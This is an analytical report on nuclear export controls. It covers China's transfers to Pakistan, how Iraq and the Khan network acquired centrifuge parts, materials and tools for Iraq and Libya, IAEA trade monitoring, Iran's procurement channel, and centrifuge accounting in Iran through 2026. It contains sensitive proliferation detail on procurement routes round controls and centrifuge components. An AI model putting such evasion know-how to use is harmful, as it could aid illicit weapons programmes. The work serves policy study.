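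American companies' interest in the Chinese market had weakened the case for sanctions in 1996, but in 1997 the prospect of nuclear trade with the United States also gave China a reason to adopt export controls. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but it could not take effect until the president certified that China was not helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. China issued rules on nuclear exports in September 1997 and joined the Zangger Committee in October. It also promised not to start any new nuclear projects with Iran. Clinton signed the certification in January 1998, and China added rules on dual-use nuclear goods that June.

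In October 1996, five months after China's promise, the *Washington Times* reported a CIA finding that the company behind the magnet sale had also sold a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to uninspected facilities in Pakistan. According to Kan, the CIA thought that the deal had probably needed approval from senior officials, and that Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about the destination. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken its promise, but did not say publicly whether the transfer came before or after the 11 May promise.

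China joined the NSG in 2004, with American support and over objections in Congress. On 5 May, shortly before the group decided on its membership, China signed a contract to build Pakistan a second power reactor at Chashma. The NSG's rule requiring full-scope safeguards would have blocked the sale, but the rule exempted existing contracts. In 2010 China announced two more reactors there and argued that an earlier agreement covered them too. It agreed to supply two reactors at Karachi in 2013 and a fifth at Chashma in 2017.

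Inspectors have access to these reactors, so supplying them differs from selling the magnets. But Lincy, who directs the Wisconsin Project, argues that the reactors undermine China's commitment to the NSG and leave Pakistan free to devote more of its uninspected facilities to weapons.

### From state companies to private sellers

Some contacts continued after China adopted its new rules. In 2003 the American intelligence director reported that he could not rule out dealings between Chinese organisations and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told senators in 2004 that Chinese organisations remained involved in nuclear and missile work in Pakistan and Iran, "in some cases" without the Chinese government's knowledge.

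By 2021, according to Lincy, China's state-owned companies no longer sold equipment for making weapons material without inspections. China remained a regular source of sensitive goods, but the sellers were now mostly private companies and individuals dealing in dual-use items. She called the government's response passive at best, because it neither prevented these exports nor punished the exporters. State companies had not left the trade entirely. In 2017 one of them, Wuhan Sanjiang, shipped parts suitable for missile transporters and launchers to an organisation connected with Pakistan's nuclear and missile work.

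Responsibility is harder to establish when the seller is a private trader. In 1996 American officials at least knew that the seller belonged to the Chinese state. A private trader may buy parts from a manufacturer who knows nothing about the final customer, and Beijing can more plausibly say that it knew nothing either. The United States has often responded by penalising the traders. By January 2006 the Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese companies and individuals 15 times, but these sanctions were for missile and chemical transfers, and none were imposed on the Chinese government itself.

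The Nuclear Suppliers Group notes in its 2026 slides that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every country to establish domestic controls against the spread of nuclear weapons and related materials. China's rules already cover dual-use nuclear goods, so Lincy's complaint is about enforcement. Foreign governments can encourage China to enforce its rules or penalise it for failing to, but they cannot enforce those rules themselves.

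## How Iraq and the Khan network obtained parts despite the controls

China had not joined the NSG when one of its companies sold ring magnets to Pakistan. Iraq, by contrast, bought most of its centrifuge technology in West Germany, Switzerland and Britain, whose governments had accepted the NSG's guidelines in the 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network later supplied Libya from 13 countries, eight of which belonged to the NSG by then.

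### Iraq's first choice of method

Iraq decided to enrich uranium in secret after Israel bombed its French-built reactor in June 1981. Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraqi scientists preferred electromagnetic separation, partly because the main equipment was not on international control lists. In this method, a magnet bends the paths of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more tightly. Gaseous diffusion needed many controlled items that Iraq could not make, and centrifuges seemed too difficult. Albright took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War and later interviewed many of the Iraqis involved.

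Export controls were therefore one reason Iraq chose a poor method. By January 1991 its electromagnetic machines had produced about 1.3 kilograms of uranium, nearly all of it enriched to well below 10 per cent. Iraq also chose this method because the Americans had published much of the technology, and because large, stationary machines suited inexperienced engineers better than small centrifuges.

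Iraq began work on centrifuges in 1987 at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. The team started with an old American design from the open literature and imported the raw materials, motors and frequency converters from Europe. Iraqi workshops made many of the other parts but lacked accurate machine tools and people experienced in such precise work, so they had to reject a large share of what they made.

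### A company with seven employees

In early 1988 the Iraqis turned to H+H Metalform, a German manufacturer of flow-forming machines, which roll metal into thin, precise tubes. H+H was already working for Iraq's missile programme. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001) describes how dependent the company had become on Iraqi business. It had seven employees, and its 1984 sales were about 1 million Deutschmarks. In 1987 Iraq offered it a contract worth 27.4 million. When German banks would not lend H+H the money to start work, the Iraqi official behind the contract lent it 5.5 million, and in return an Iraqi company took half of H+H for ten years. Iraq soon reduced the debt to 3 million, so the owners gained 2.5 million marks before they had built any machines. By August 1990 Iraqi business had brought in about 40 million marks for machines and 16 million in commissions.

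H+H earned the commissions by finding other suppliers. According to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study on exportcontrols.info by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) that draws on trial evidence and interviews, H+H's introductions to German centrifuge experts were more important than anything it sold. Two of these experts, Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, had worked at MAN, which developed centrifuges for Urenco's German partner. In August 1988 Stemmler carried a thick stack of drawings and reports, some of them classified, to Baghdad. Controls on parts could not have stopped him. Secrecy rules were supposed to, but they failed, as they had when Khan took the Dutch designs in the 1970s.

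Accounts differ on how much H+H's owners understood. A senior Iraqi scientist said he had asked them directly for help with centrifuges. Dietrich Hinze, one of the owners, said the requests came piecemeal and did not mention centrifuges. A German court convicted senior H+H officials in 1994 of breaking export law, but the charges concerned weapons and missiles. Prosecutors learned the details of the centrifuge work in 1995 and 1996 and brought no further charges.

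### Buying the factory before the machine worked

By late 1988 Iraq had good drawings but no working centrifuge of the new type. Its managers debated whether to perfect one machine before ordering equipment for a factory, and decided to order straight away. Early orders would waste money if the design changed, but waiting would give Western intelligence agencies longer to notice the programme and interfere with its purchases.

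Iraq planned to order components for about 50 centrifuges from European companies, stock up on materials and sensitive parts for a few thousand more, and buy the machine tools to make centrifuges at home. It gave drawings to two companies in Germany, one in Britain and one in Switzerland. Some of these companies made the components as samples to demonstrate machine tools that Iraq was thinking of buying. Tighter export controls prevented Iraq from completing all 50 sets, but according to Albright it received enough for its research.

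The tools were for Al Furat, a factory south of Baghdad. *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s* (Albright, 2002) reports that it was to make 1,000 centrifuges a year at first and 4,000 later. The planners planned for high output because they expected to reject many parts. Albright estimates that 1,500 machines of the early Iraqi design could have made about 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, which he counts as enough for one bomb. Even if Al Furat had scrapped half its output, a year's production at the higher rate would have supplied enough machines for a plant of that size.

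Secrecy slowed the factory down. In autumn 1989 Iraq hired the German company Interatom and the British company ITSC to build two buildings with controlled temperature and clean air. Interatom thought its building, worth about 25 million marks, was a workshop for making tubes. The Iraqis spent months designing rooms whose purpose they could not explain to the builder, while keeping their centrifuge staff away from the builder's employees. They also kept changing the plans, at one point enlarging the test cascade from 36 machines to 120. Neither building was ready when the war began in January 1991.

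### From steel to carbon fibre

H+H had agreed to supply about 50 maraging steel rotors as a stopgap until Iraq could make its own, but the company could not make them accurately enough. At a meeting in July 1989, according to the minutes, the Iraqis complained that H+H "must put much more efforts" into the work. Its employees worked long hours without success, and Hinze concluded that H+H's machines had not been built precisely enough for rotors. Busse had struggled with the same task at MAN, where a former scientist remembered the staff treasuring the first tube that met the specification.

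Iraq had the maraging steel it needed, but turning it into tubes was the obstacle. After Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq handed inspectors 17 tonnes of the steel that it had hidden and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges. No NSG list yet covered these materials.

The failure with steel helped push Iraq towards carbon fibre, according to *Nuclear*, the report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. Carbon-fibre rotors are harder to design, but the equipment to make them costs less, and production is easier once mastered.

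Iraq found Karl-Heinz Schaab through Stemmler. Schaab was a former MAN technician who ran a small company making composite parts for car and computer manufacturers. In a statement that ISIS published, he said he had hoped to give his employees better-paid and more skilled work, and had believed that Stemmler was setting up a university laboratory in Baghdad. He admitted that he had been too naive. His account is hard to accept in full, because he knew the work was for centrifuges and sold the Iraqis a set of restricted drawings for 100,000 marks, of which he kept 80 per cent.

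Schaab made 38 carbon-fibre rotors, according to the second part of the exportcontrols.info study. The Iraq Survey Group mentions about 20, perhaps because it counted only one of several orders. By mid-1990, the Iraqis had built two centrifuges with his rotors and tested one with uranium hexafluoride.

German officials had come close to finding out. In July 1989 police questioned Stemmler, Busse and Hinze for a day about helping Iraq, then released them without charge. Hinze said the police mainly wanted to know whether the men had filed the right export applications. Schaab remembered a 15-minute visit in which the police told him that business with Iraq needed a licence. Early in 1990 the government refused him a licence for three cars he had armoured for the same Iraqi customers, but no licensing officer ever reviewed the rotors.

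### What the embargo stopped

To make its own carbon-fibre rotors, Iraq needed a machine to wind the fibre into tubes. It ordered one from the Swiss company Alwo in September 1989. The machine needed a German electronic controller, and Alwo lost months trying to get an export licence for it. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo. Iraq had the machine sent through Singapore, but it got no further than Jordan, where the IAEA found it in an Amman warehouse in 1995.

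The licensing delay of a few months would probably not have denied Iraq the machine on its own, but it may have kept the machine in Europe until the embargo began. No licensing officer could have foreseen the invasion that led to the embargo.

The Iraq Survey Group found that the embargo also kept out a large consignment of carbon fibre and that Iraq could not produce suitable fibre itself. In January 1991 the programme could not form its steel into good rotors or wind the carbon fibre it had. It was running a single centrifuge on a test stand. Iraq had planned to open a plant with 1,000 machines in 1994.

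The centrifuge sites survived the war because the allies did not know about them, and Iraq left both out of its first declaration to the inspectors. The IAEA (1991) reported that its eighth inspection, in November, had identified the makers of several pieces of equipment despite Iraq's persistent efforts to hide who they were. Inspectors eventually destroyed or disabled some 600 tons of alloys useful for weapons or enrichment, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists. Albright remarks that Western governments closed particular loopholes only after a major scandal. The 1992 dual-use list fits that pattern.

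### Libya orders ten thousand machines

Libya had far less industry than Iraq, and for years it failed to build a working centrifuge. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs the programme from inspections, shipping papers and interviews, including some with members of Khan's network. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without success. Khan offered his technology in January 1984, but a Libyan official judged it too demanding for the country.

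Libya changed its mind and reached an agreement with Khan in 1991. It received drawings and some components before a 1992 Security Council embargo stopped the delivery. Much of the remaining equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where it was still available to Iran's secret programme. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen this equipment and received some of it.

The network resumed deliveries to Libya after 1995. In 1997 it supplied 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. These were L-1s, the IAEA's name for Libya's version of the aluminium P-1. Even with assembled machines, Libya did not successfully test one until October 2000. It then began to install three small cascades totalling 92 machines, but had finished none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons.

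By then Libya had placed a much bigger order. It received two L-2s, its version of the steel P-2, in September 2000, then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the number to 10,000. It also ordered piping, vacuum equipment and motor drives. Glaser puts the P-2's capacity at 5 to 6 units of separative work a year. At that rate, if Libya could have kept all 10,000 machines running, they could have produced roughly 220 to 265 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for about 15 bombs at 15 kilograms each.

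Khan's associates acted as general contractors. The IAEA found that the know-how came from one source, while intermediaries ordered parts from manufacturers in other countries. A workshop that receives a drawing of one component may not know what the finished machine does. Even when a part is on the trigger list, someone has to recognise it before anyone applies for a licence.

Accounts of the network often stress workshops in countries with weak export controls. The IAEA's list of countries gives a more mixed picture:

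| NSG members by 2002 | Outside the NSG |
|---|---|
| Germany, Italy, Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey | Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |

The list does not show how much came from each country, so NSG members may have supplied only a small part of the total. But extending the NSG's rules to the other five countries would not have been enough to stop the network.

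Large quantities of L-2 components began to reach Libya in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts. The network may have been unable to get these made, just as H+H had failed with rotors, or it may have planned to deliver them last. It had sold Libya a precision machine workshop in late 2001 to support the centrifuge programme, so Libya may have been meant to make some of the rotating parts itself.

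### The BBC China

In October 2003 a German-owned cargo ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the Khan network, and at their governments' request the owner diverted the ship to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed five containers of parts. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made the parts to order and said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

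Licensing contributed nothing to the seizure, which depended on knowing which containers to look for. Malaysia did not belong to the NSG and had no general law controlling exports of such goods, and the ship had already left Dubai.

Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003 and announced on 19 December that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure came too late to explain why the talks began, but it made it much harder for Libya to keep part of the programme hidden.

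Libya gave inspectors prompt access to sites and people. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee, and more followed by sea. The network had also delivered about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, a tenth of the amount Libya had discussed with it. It had supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon too, which are now outside Libya under IAEA seal. The agency found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon or could make weapon components. In March 2004 the agency's board ruled that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement but commended it for putting matters right, and the IAEA (2004) reported this to the Security Council.

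According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, a news report from mid-2004, Libya had disclosed that some of the materials it ordered were missing, and officials in Washington worried that someone else had them. The IAEA was also concerned because the network had kept much of its sensitive information, including information on weapon design, in electronic form. Even after centrifuges have been flown out, nobody can be sure of having collected every copy of a file.

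### Following the buyers upstream

A buyer who cannot get a finished part can look for the material and tools to make it. Pakistan had done something similar when it bought inverter components in Montreal after Britain restricted complete inverters. Iraq expected controls to tighten, so it pursued parts, materials and tools at the same time without waiting for a refusal. Libya started with complete machines, went on to parts and then bought a workshop.

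| What the buyer needs | Iraq, 1987–1990 | Libya, 1995–2003 | Present NSG control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete centrifuges | None | 20 L-1s and two L-2s | Trigger list |
| Parts | Some of the 50 sets, and about 38 rotors | Parts for 200 L-1s; many L-2 parts, none of them rotating | Trigger list |
| Materials | Maraging steel and carbon fibre | Not itemised by the IAEA | Dual-use list |
| Tools | Flow-forming machines; the winding machine got only as far as Jordan | A precision machine workshop | Dual-use list |

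Supplier governments had controlled centrifuge parts in the 1980s, and in 1992 they too turned to the materials and tools used to make them. Western governments had restricted machine tools during the Cold War, but mainly to keep them from the Soviet Union and its allies. Under the NSG's list, sales of accurate machines to ordinary customers elsewhere may also need a licence. The list covers most lathes and milling machines that can position a cutting tool to better than 6 micrometres, less than a tenth of the width of a human hair.

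Flow-forming machines have many legitimate buyers in the car, aircraft and medical industries, and even a military buyer may have no nuclear purpose. By 1991 H+H had sold Iraq nine of them. UN inspectors counted eight at one plant in February 1993. Iraqi officials said they had used them to make rockets, and the original contract had been for missile work. An export control officer who had only a machine's specification could not have told whether it would be used to make tubes for rockets or for centrifuges.

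Performance thresholds help to identify which orders might be for centrifuges. In 2002 an Iraqi state workshop ordered a machine for balancing rotating equipment. UN rules for Iraq restricted balancing machines that ran at more than 5,000 revolutions per minute or suited thin hollow cylinders. This one ran at 3,000 and was intended for components weighing hundreds of kilograms. The Iraq Survey Group could not explain why the order had bypassed the usual purchasing channels, but found no evidence that it was for centrifuges.

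A control on a tool also has to last longer than a control on a part. A rotor goes into one centrifuge, but a lathe may work for decades and pass through several owners, so a truthful statement from the first buyer may not hold for later ones. Some manufacturers now fit their machines with sensors that lock the controls if the machine is moved, and the controls stay locked until the new location has been checked. This protects new machines better than the many older ones on the second-hand market.

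Machine tools are of limited use without skilled people. Schaab thought that Iraq had well-educated scientists and machine operators but lacked technicians who could turn a design into a series of machining steps, so he did that work himself. A country without such technicians gains less from a smuggled machine than one would expect from its price, and more from a retired engineer, who can travel there without an export licence unless national law also covers technical help.

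### Resolution 1540

In April 2004, six months after the seizure of the BBC China, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. Unlike the NSG's guidelines, the resolution binds every UN member. It requires states to prohibit private individuals and groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials and equipment. States must have laws covering exports, transit, trans-shipment (moving goods from one ship to another on the way) and brokering. These provisions address what the network did in Dubai, where it stored and forwarded goods made elsewhere.

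The resolution leaves each government to decide what "appropriate effective" controls are. It calls on states to draw up their own control lists "when necessary", but does not require them to adopt the NSG's. A Security Council committee collects national reports and arranges help for governments that ask for it, but cannot penalise a state for doing too little.

The resolution did most to address the lack of export laws outside the NSG, shown in the right-hand column of the table of supplier countries. The eight NSG members in the table already had such laws, and their difficulty was recognising the goods and the customer. Other countries were slow to pass new laws. The United Arab Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007, and Malaysia, where the parts on the BBC China were made, passed one in 2010.

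## What purchases reveal about hidden plants, and where they mislead

Every supplier that Iraq and Libya dealt with had some record of the business, such as an enquiry, a drawing or an invoice. Anyone with enough of these records could have worked out that a centrifuge programme existed without finding a building. Export controls bring more of these records to a government's attention, and in that sense they can replace finding a plant.

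### From an order to a warning

The process starts when a seller applies for a licence. A buyer who hides the real purpose or uses an intermediary gives more people a chance to notice something wrong. Enquiries that never become orders can also be informative. Tarvainen, then head of the IAEA's trade analysis unit, wrote in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that secret programmes have to buy sensitive items on the open market, and that the traces they leave may give early warning.

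When a government refuses a licence, it tells the other NSG members. According to *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2017), a supplier that wants to sell the same or similar goods to the refused buyer must first ask the refusing government for its reasons. Three governments that have each seen one odd order can then discover that the orders came from the same customer.

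Analysts next try to work out what the buyer is building. High-strength steel tubes suggest one kind of rotor, and carbon fibre with a winding machine suggests another. The number of bearings or magnets gives a rough idea of the plant's size, though a buyer may also be stocking up on spares. Britain learnt of Pakistan's plans from an order for inverters. None of these goods reveals where the plant is, because a seller usually knows only the delivery address.

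Somebody also has to recognise that the clues matter. Tarvainen writes that the IAEA had picked up "weak indications" in Libya before December 2003 but did not know whether they were important. Some governments had been following the signs for a while.

### What governments report to the IAEA

The IAEA gets some trade information under the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. For each export of listed nuclear equipment, a government that has accepted the protocol reports what the equipment is, how much there is and where the buyer will use it, as set out in the European version, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*. The agency can ask the importing government to confirm the details. Governments also report some of what their own industries make, and the list of activities in *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes* (1998) begins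 with making centrifuge rotor tubes and assembling centrifuges.

These reports could expose a contradiction, such as rotor tubes arriving in a country that has declared no centrifuge work. But export reports are due 60 days after the end of each quarter, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), so the agency may not hear about a shipment for five months.

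A more serious weakness is that the export reports cover equipment made for nuclear use, while a secret programme mostly buys goods with ordinary uses. A government may also be unaware of what passes through its free-trade zones, or may be running the secret programme itself. The IAEA's staff once proposed that the board ask all members to volunteer information on exports, refusals and suspicious enquiries, but the committee that considered this could not agree on any recommendations. By the end of 2007 the agency had instead approached about 20 governments individually, and several were passing on refusals and unfilled enquiries. In 2009 it still did not regularly receive the refusals that NSG members shared with one another.

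The agency also studies public trade records. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how an analyst compares a government's declarations with customs statistics, looking for differences in quantities, dates, suppliers and recipients. Analysts examine some goods, including carbon fibre, case by case. If they find a discrepancy, the agency can question the government or send inspectors.

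Customs statistics were not designed to find hidden enrichment plants, and a single customs code can cover both controlled and ordinary goods. In *Understanding nuclear trade*, Versino, Cojazzi and Contini give the example of pressure transducers, which can measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride in a centrifuge plant. Exporters record them under the same code as ordinary pressure gauges. The controlled kind costs around $1,000, so the researchers kept only the monthly totals with an average price between $800 and $1,200. The remaining records pointed to trade worth asking about, but they could not show that the instruments were for enrichment, because chemical plants and chip factories buy them too.

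*Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* estimates how likely goods under a customs code are to be on the NSG's lists, and then how likely the listed goods are to be for nuclear use. These probabilities multiply, so if one shipment in 20 contains a listed item and one listed item in 100 is for a nuclear programme, only one shipment in 2,000 contains a listed item for a nuclear programme. An analyst who queried every shipment would spend almost all the time on innocent trade.

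This makes trade data better for checking a suspicion than for starting one. IAEA analysts also use the data to estimate how quickly a country could produce weapons material, which affects how often inspectors visit, according to *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues, 2021).

### A lawful route for Iran's purchases

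In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal also set up a "procurement channel" for goods on the NSG's lists. From January 2016, a country generally needed approval from the UN Security Council to sell Iran these goods. Some sales for specified projects, including power reactors, required only a notification.

The British government's guidance, *Exporting to Iran through the Procurement Channel*, describes how this worked for a company. The company applied for an ordinary export licence, gave the full technical specification and supplied an end-use statement signed by an Iranian government body. If British officials approved, they sent the case to the UN. A working group of seven countries, including Iran, then had 20 working days to decide by consensus and could extend this to 30. The Security Council had another five days, according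 to VCDNP's *The JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2017), a report of a meeting at a Vienna research centre.

The channel could provide a warning even if Iran refused to use it. Under a complete ban, a car factory and a secret enrichment plant would both have to buy carbon fibre illegally, so an illegal purchase would reveal little about its purpose. If the car factory could buy the fibre lawfully, an illegal purchase would be harder to explain.

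Albright and Stricker list the first 16 proposals, which countries had submitted by mid-June 2017. The goods included machine tools, frequency changers and carbon fibre. Six were for the car industry, and others were for oil and gas, drinks cans and dentistry. About two-thirds of the proposals came from Germany, and some seem to have involved equipment that Germany had refused to sell before the deal.

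Albright and Stricker criticized the arrangement. Iran had used some of these same industries as cover for illegal purchases, yet agencies typically had one to five days to examine a proposal. For dual-use goods, only the supplying country had the right to check what happened to them in Iran, and they knew of no country that had done so.

Business through the channel remained slow. Iran's representative, Behzad Saberi, told the Vienna meeting that companies were still learning how the channel worked and were nervous about new sanctions. He also said that Iranian industry had adapted to years of sanctions by making the goods itself or changing its production lines to do without them. By March 2018, no proposal had come through China, which Iran had often used for illegal purchases. In *Iran Nuclear Deal Procurement Channel Update*, Albright and Stricker (2018) asked whether Iran was bypassing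 the channel.

The low numbers fit both explanations. They would be easier to interpret if someone had independently examined suspected violations. The Washington Institute points out that the country that made the goods told the Security Council whether they needed review, and that nobody outside that country checked. Saberi's explanation is less reassuring than he intended, because a factory that makes its own controlled parts places no foreign orders to detect.

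By December 2024 the channel had handled 52 proposals from five countries (Frazier, 2024, *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*). That was fewer than six a year for an importing country of more than 80 million people. The Security Council had approved 37 and turned down five, and the applicants had withdrawn ten. Decisions took 50 days on average.

The working group continued after the United States left the deal in May 2018. It met five times between December 2024 and May 2025, bringing its total to 99 meetings, but had no proposals to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

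France, Germany and Britain then used a procedure in the deal to bring back the UN resolutions of 2006 to 2010. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the measures took effect on 28 September 2025. They again restrict trade in goods with nuclear uses, according to *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025). Russia and China denied that the move was valid, but on their view too the channel ended that autumn, because the resolution that created it expired on 18 October.

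### What exposed Iraq, Natanz and Fordow

Before 1991 Western governments had plenty of evidence that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons. In March 1990 British customs officers seized capacitors bound for Iraq that were suitable for detonating a bomb. German police had already questioned the men helping Iraq with its centrifuges. But these clues did not lead anyone to the enrichment sites.

Inspectors discovered the programme because Iraq had lost a war and had to admit them. In the summer of 1991, information from an Iraqi defector helped them look for the electromagnetic equipment, and they photographed lorries carrying it away from a site near Fallujah. Iraq then admitted to several enrichment programmes but still hid much of the centrifuge work, which emerged mainly after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995. Suppliers' records were most useful once inspectors knew that the programme existed and could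 use the records to check what Iraq told them.

Iran had been buying centrifuge technology since the 1980s. In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named Natanz at a press conference in Washington and described it as a plant for nuclear fuel. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images to identify it as a probable centrifuge plant, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. American officials said they had already known about the site. The group had also named a company, Kalaye Electric, as a front for the project, and Iran later admitted testing centrifuges there. Knowledge of Iran's purchasing may therefore have helped somebody find Natanz, but the public learnt of it from a group informed by either a source inside Iran or a friendly intelligence service.

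Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, became public in September 2009. Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter on 21 September, and four days later the American, French and British leaders announced that they knew about it. Their officials said intelligence agencies had watched the construction for several years and that Iran had disclosed the plant after learning that it had been discovered. The officials did not explain how the agencies had found it, so an order for equipment may have played a part.

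By 2009, however, Iran was making its own centrifuges for Natanz, a plant that inspectors visited. It could have supplied the about 3,000 centrifuges planned for Fordow from the same workshops and stocks of imported material. A foreign supplier could not have told an order for Natanz from an order for Fordow. A country with no declared enrichment can't disguise its orders as supplies for a declared plant, although North Korea's plant stayed out of public view until the government showed it to American visitors in 2010.

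### Tubes for rockets

Purchases can also suggest a plant that does not exist. In early 2001 the CIA learnt that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. Each tube was 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with a wall 3.3 millimetres thick. In June, officials seized a shipment in Jordan.

The tubes met the NSG's description of controlled aluminium, and Iran's basic centrifuge uses the same alloy. CIA analysts noticed that the inside diameter was close to that of a 1950s centrifuge designed by the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe. They argued that Iraq was paying too much and demanding too much precision for ordinary rocket tubes.

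Specialists at the Energy Department, which had run America's centrifuge programme, disagreed. Iraq already used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions as bodies for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket copied from an Italian one. The tube walls were about three times too thick for a good centrifuge and would have made the rotor needlessly heavy. Their protective coating was useful on a rocket stored outdoors but could react badly with uranium gas. The specialists accepted that Iraq could have converted the tubes with enough work, but considered this an unlikely way to build a centrifuge.

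In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American agencies' joint assessment, most agencies sided with the CIA and treated the tubes as strong evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Energy Department also believed the programme had restarted, but for other reasons, and it disagreed about the tubes. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both conclusions, citing the very large quantity of tubes and Iraq's unusual carelessness about secrecy. Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned the disagreement when he presented the tubes to the Security Council in February 2003, but he gave more weight to the CIA's case.

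The dispute is easier to follow with the standard rule for updating a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | centrifuges) / P(evidence | no centrifuges)

The details of Iraq's tube orders were evidence of a centrifuge program only to the extent that they were more likely if Iraq was building centrifuges than if it was not. The tubes' alloy and diameter suited a centrifuge, but an Iraqi rocket factory would have ordered the same alloy and diameter, so they should have changed the odds of a centrifuge program very little. The thick wall and the coating were more likely on a rocket and should have lowered those odds. Signs of concealment were also weak evidence, because UN rules barred Iraq from importing these tubes for any purpose without permission.

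Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported on 7 March 2003 that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have been able to redesign them for that use. His inspectors had traced the tubes' tight tolerances to the 1980s, when Iraqi engineers copied them from a few imported rockets, and found that later teams had adjusted them to improve the rocket's poor performance. The invasion began 13 days after his report. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the tubes were for rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had resumed enrichment.

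The control list had worked as intended, because it drew attention to a sale worth investigating. The mistake was to treat a match with the list as proof of what the tubes were for. The people best able to judge the tubes had reached the right explanation within months, but their view did not prevail.

### Counting rotors and bellows

Inspectors can learn much more by counting parts in the factory than by inferring their number from scattered orders. The 2015 nuclear deal gave them this access in Iran. Iran declared its existing rotor tubes and bellows, and the IAEA could number each one and follow it into a finished centrifuge. Iran also declared the machines that made these parts, which the agency monitored continuously. The arrangement was to last 20 years.

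It addressed the problem that Fordow had exposed. A secret plant needs rotors, so if inspectors know how many a country has made and can see where most of them are, the number unaccounted for limits how many machines can be hidden. The table gives an invented example for a centrifuge with four rotor tubes joined by three bellows.

| | Rotor tubes | Bellows |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the workshops | 8,000 | 6,000 |
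| Inside 1,800 centrifuges that inspectors have seen | 7,200 | 5,400 |
| Loose or broken, and seen by inspectors | 300 | 450 |
| Missing | 500 | 150 |
| Most centrifuges the missing parts could make | 125 | 50 |

There are enough missing tubes for 125 hidden machines but enough missing bellows for only 50, so there could be at most 50. Fifty machines would do 40 units of separative work a year at the IR-1's rate of 0.8 units each, which would make less than a fifth of a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium.

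The limit holds only if inspectors know about every workshop and no finished parts arrive from abroad. Export controls still matter because they make it harder to import rotors or equip a second workshop unnoticed. The count also has to be continuous, because if nobody watches the workshops for a year, the limit rises by everything they could have made in that year.

This happened in Iran, which stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021. The cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held on to the recordings, and an attack on a workshop in June 2021 damaged some of the equipment. That September Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned his board that the lack of access was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to keep track, in a statement quoted by Crisis Group. Iran had the cameras removed in June 2022. The agency later said it had "lost continuity of knowledge"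 about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, as Frazier reported to the Security Council.

Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed in Iran's declared plants. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that there were about 22,000 just before the strikes of June 2025, including some 14,700 of the more advanced types, Iran International reported. The IAEA could not say how many more Iran had made and stored. In November 2024, France, Germany and Britain had complained that Iran was making and storing "thousands" of advanced centrifuges without monitoring.

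The strikes made Iran's centrifuges harder to count. Inspectors can subtract a centrifuge from the total only if they can find it, and many are now under collapsed buildings. Others probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors would need access to the ruins, the workshops and Iran's production records to set a new limit.

In its report of 4 June 2026, the IAEA wrote that it could not provide "any information" on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges, or say whether Iran had stopped making them. It said it had lost access to the workshops in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing began. It did estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, but it could not say where that material was a year later.

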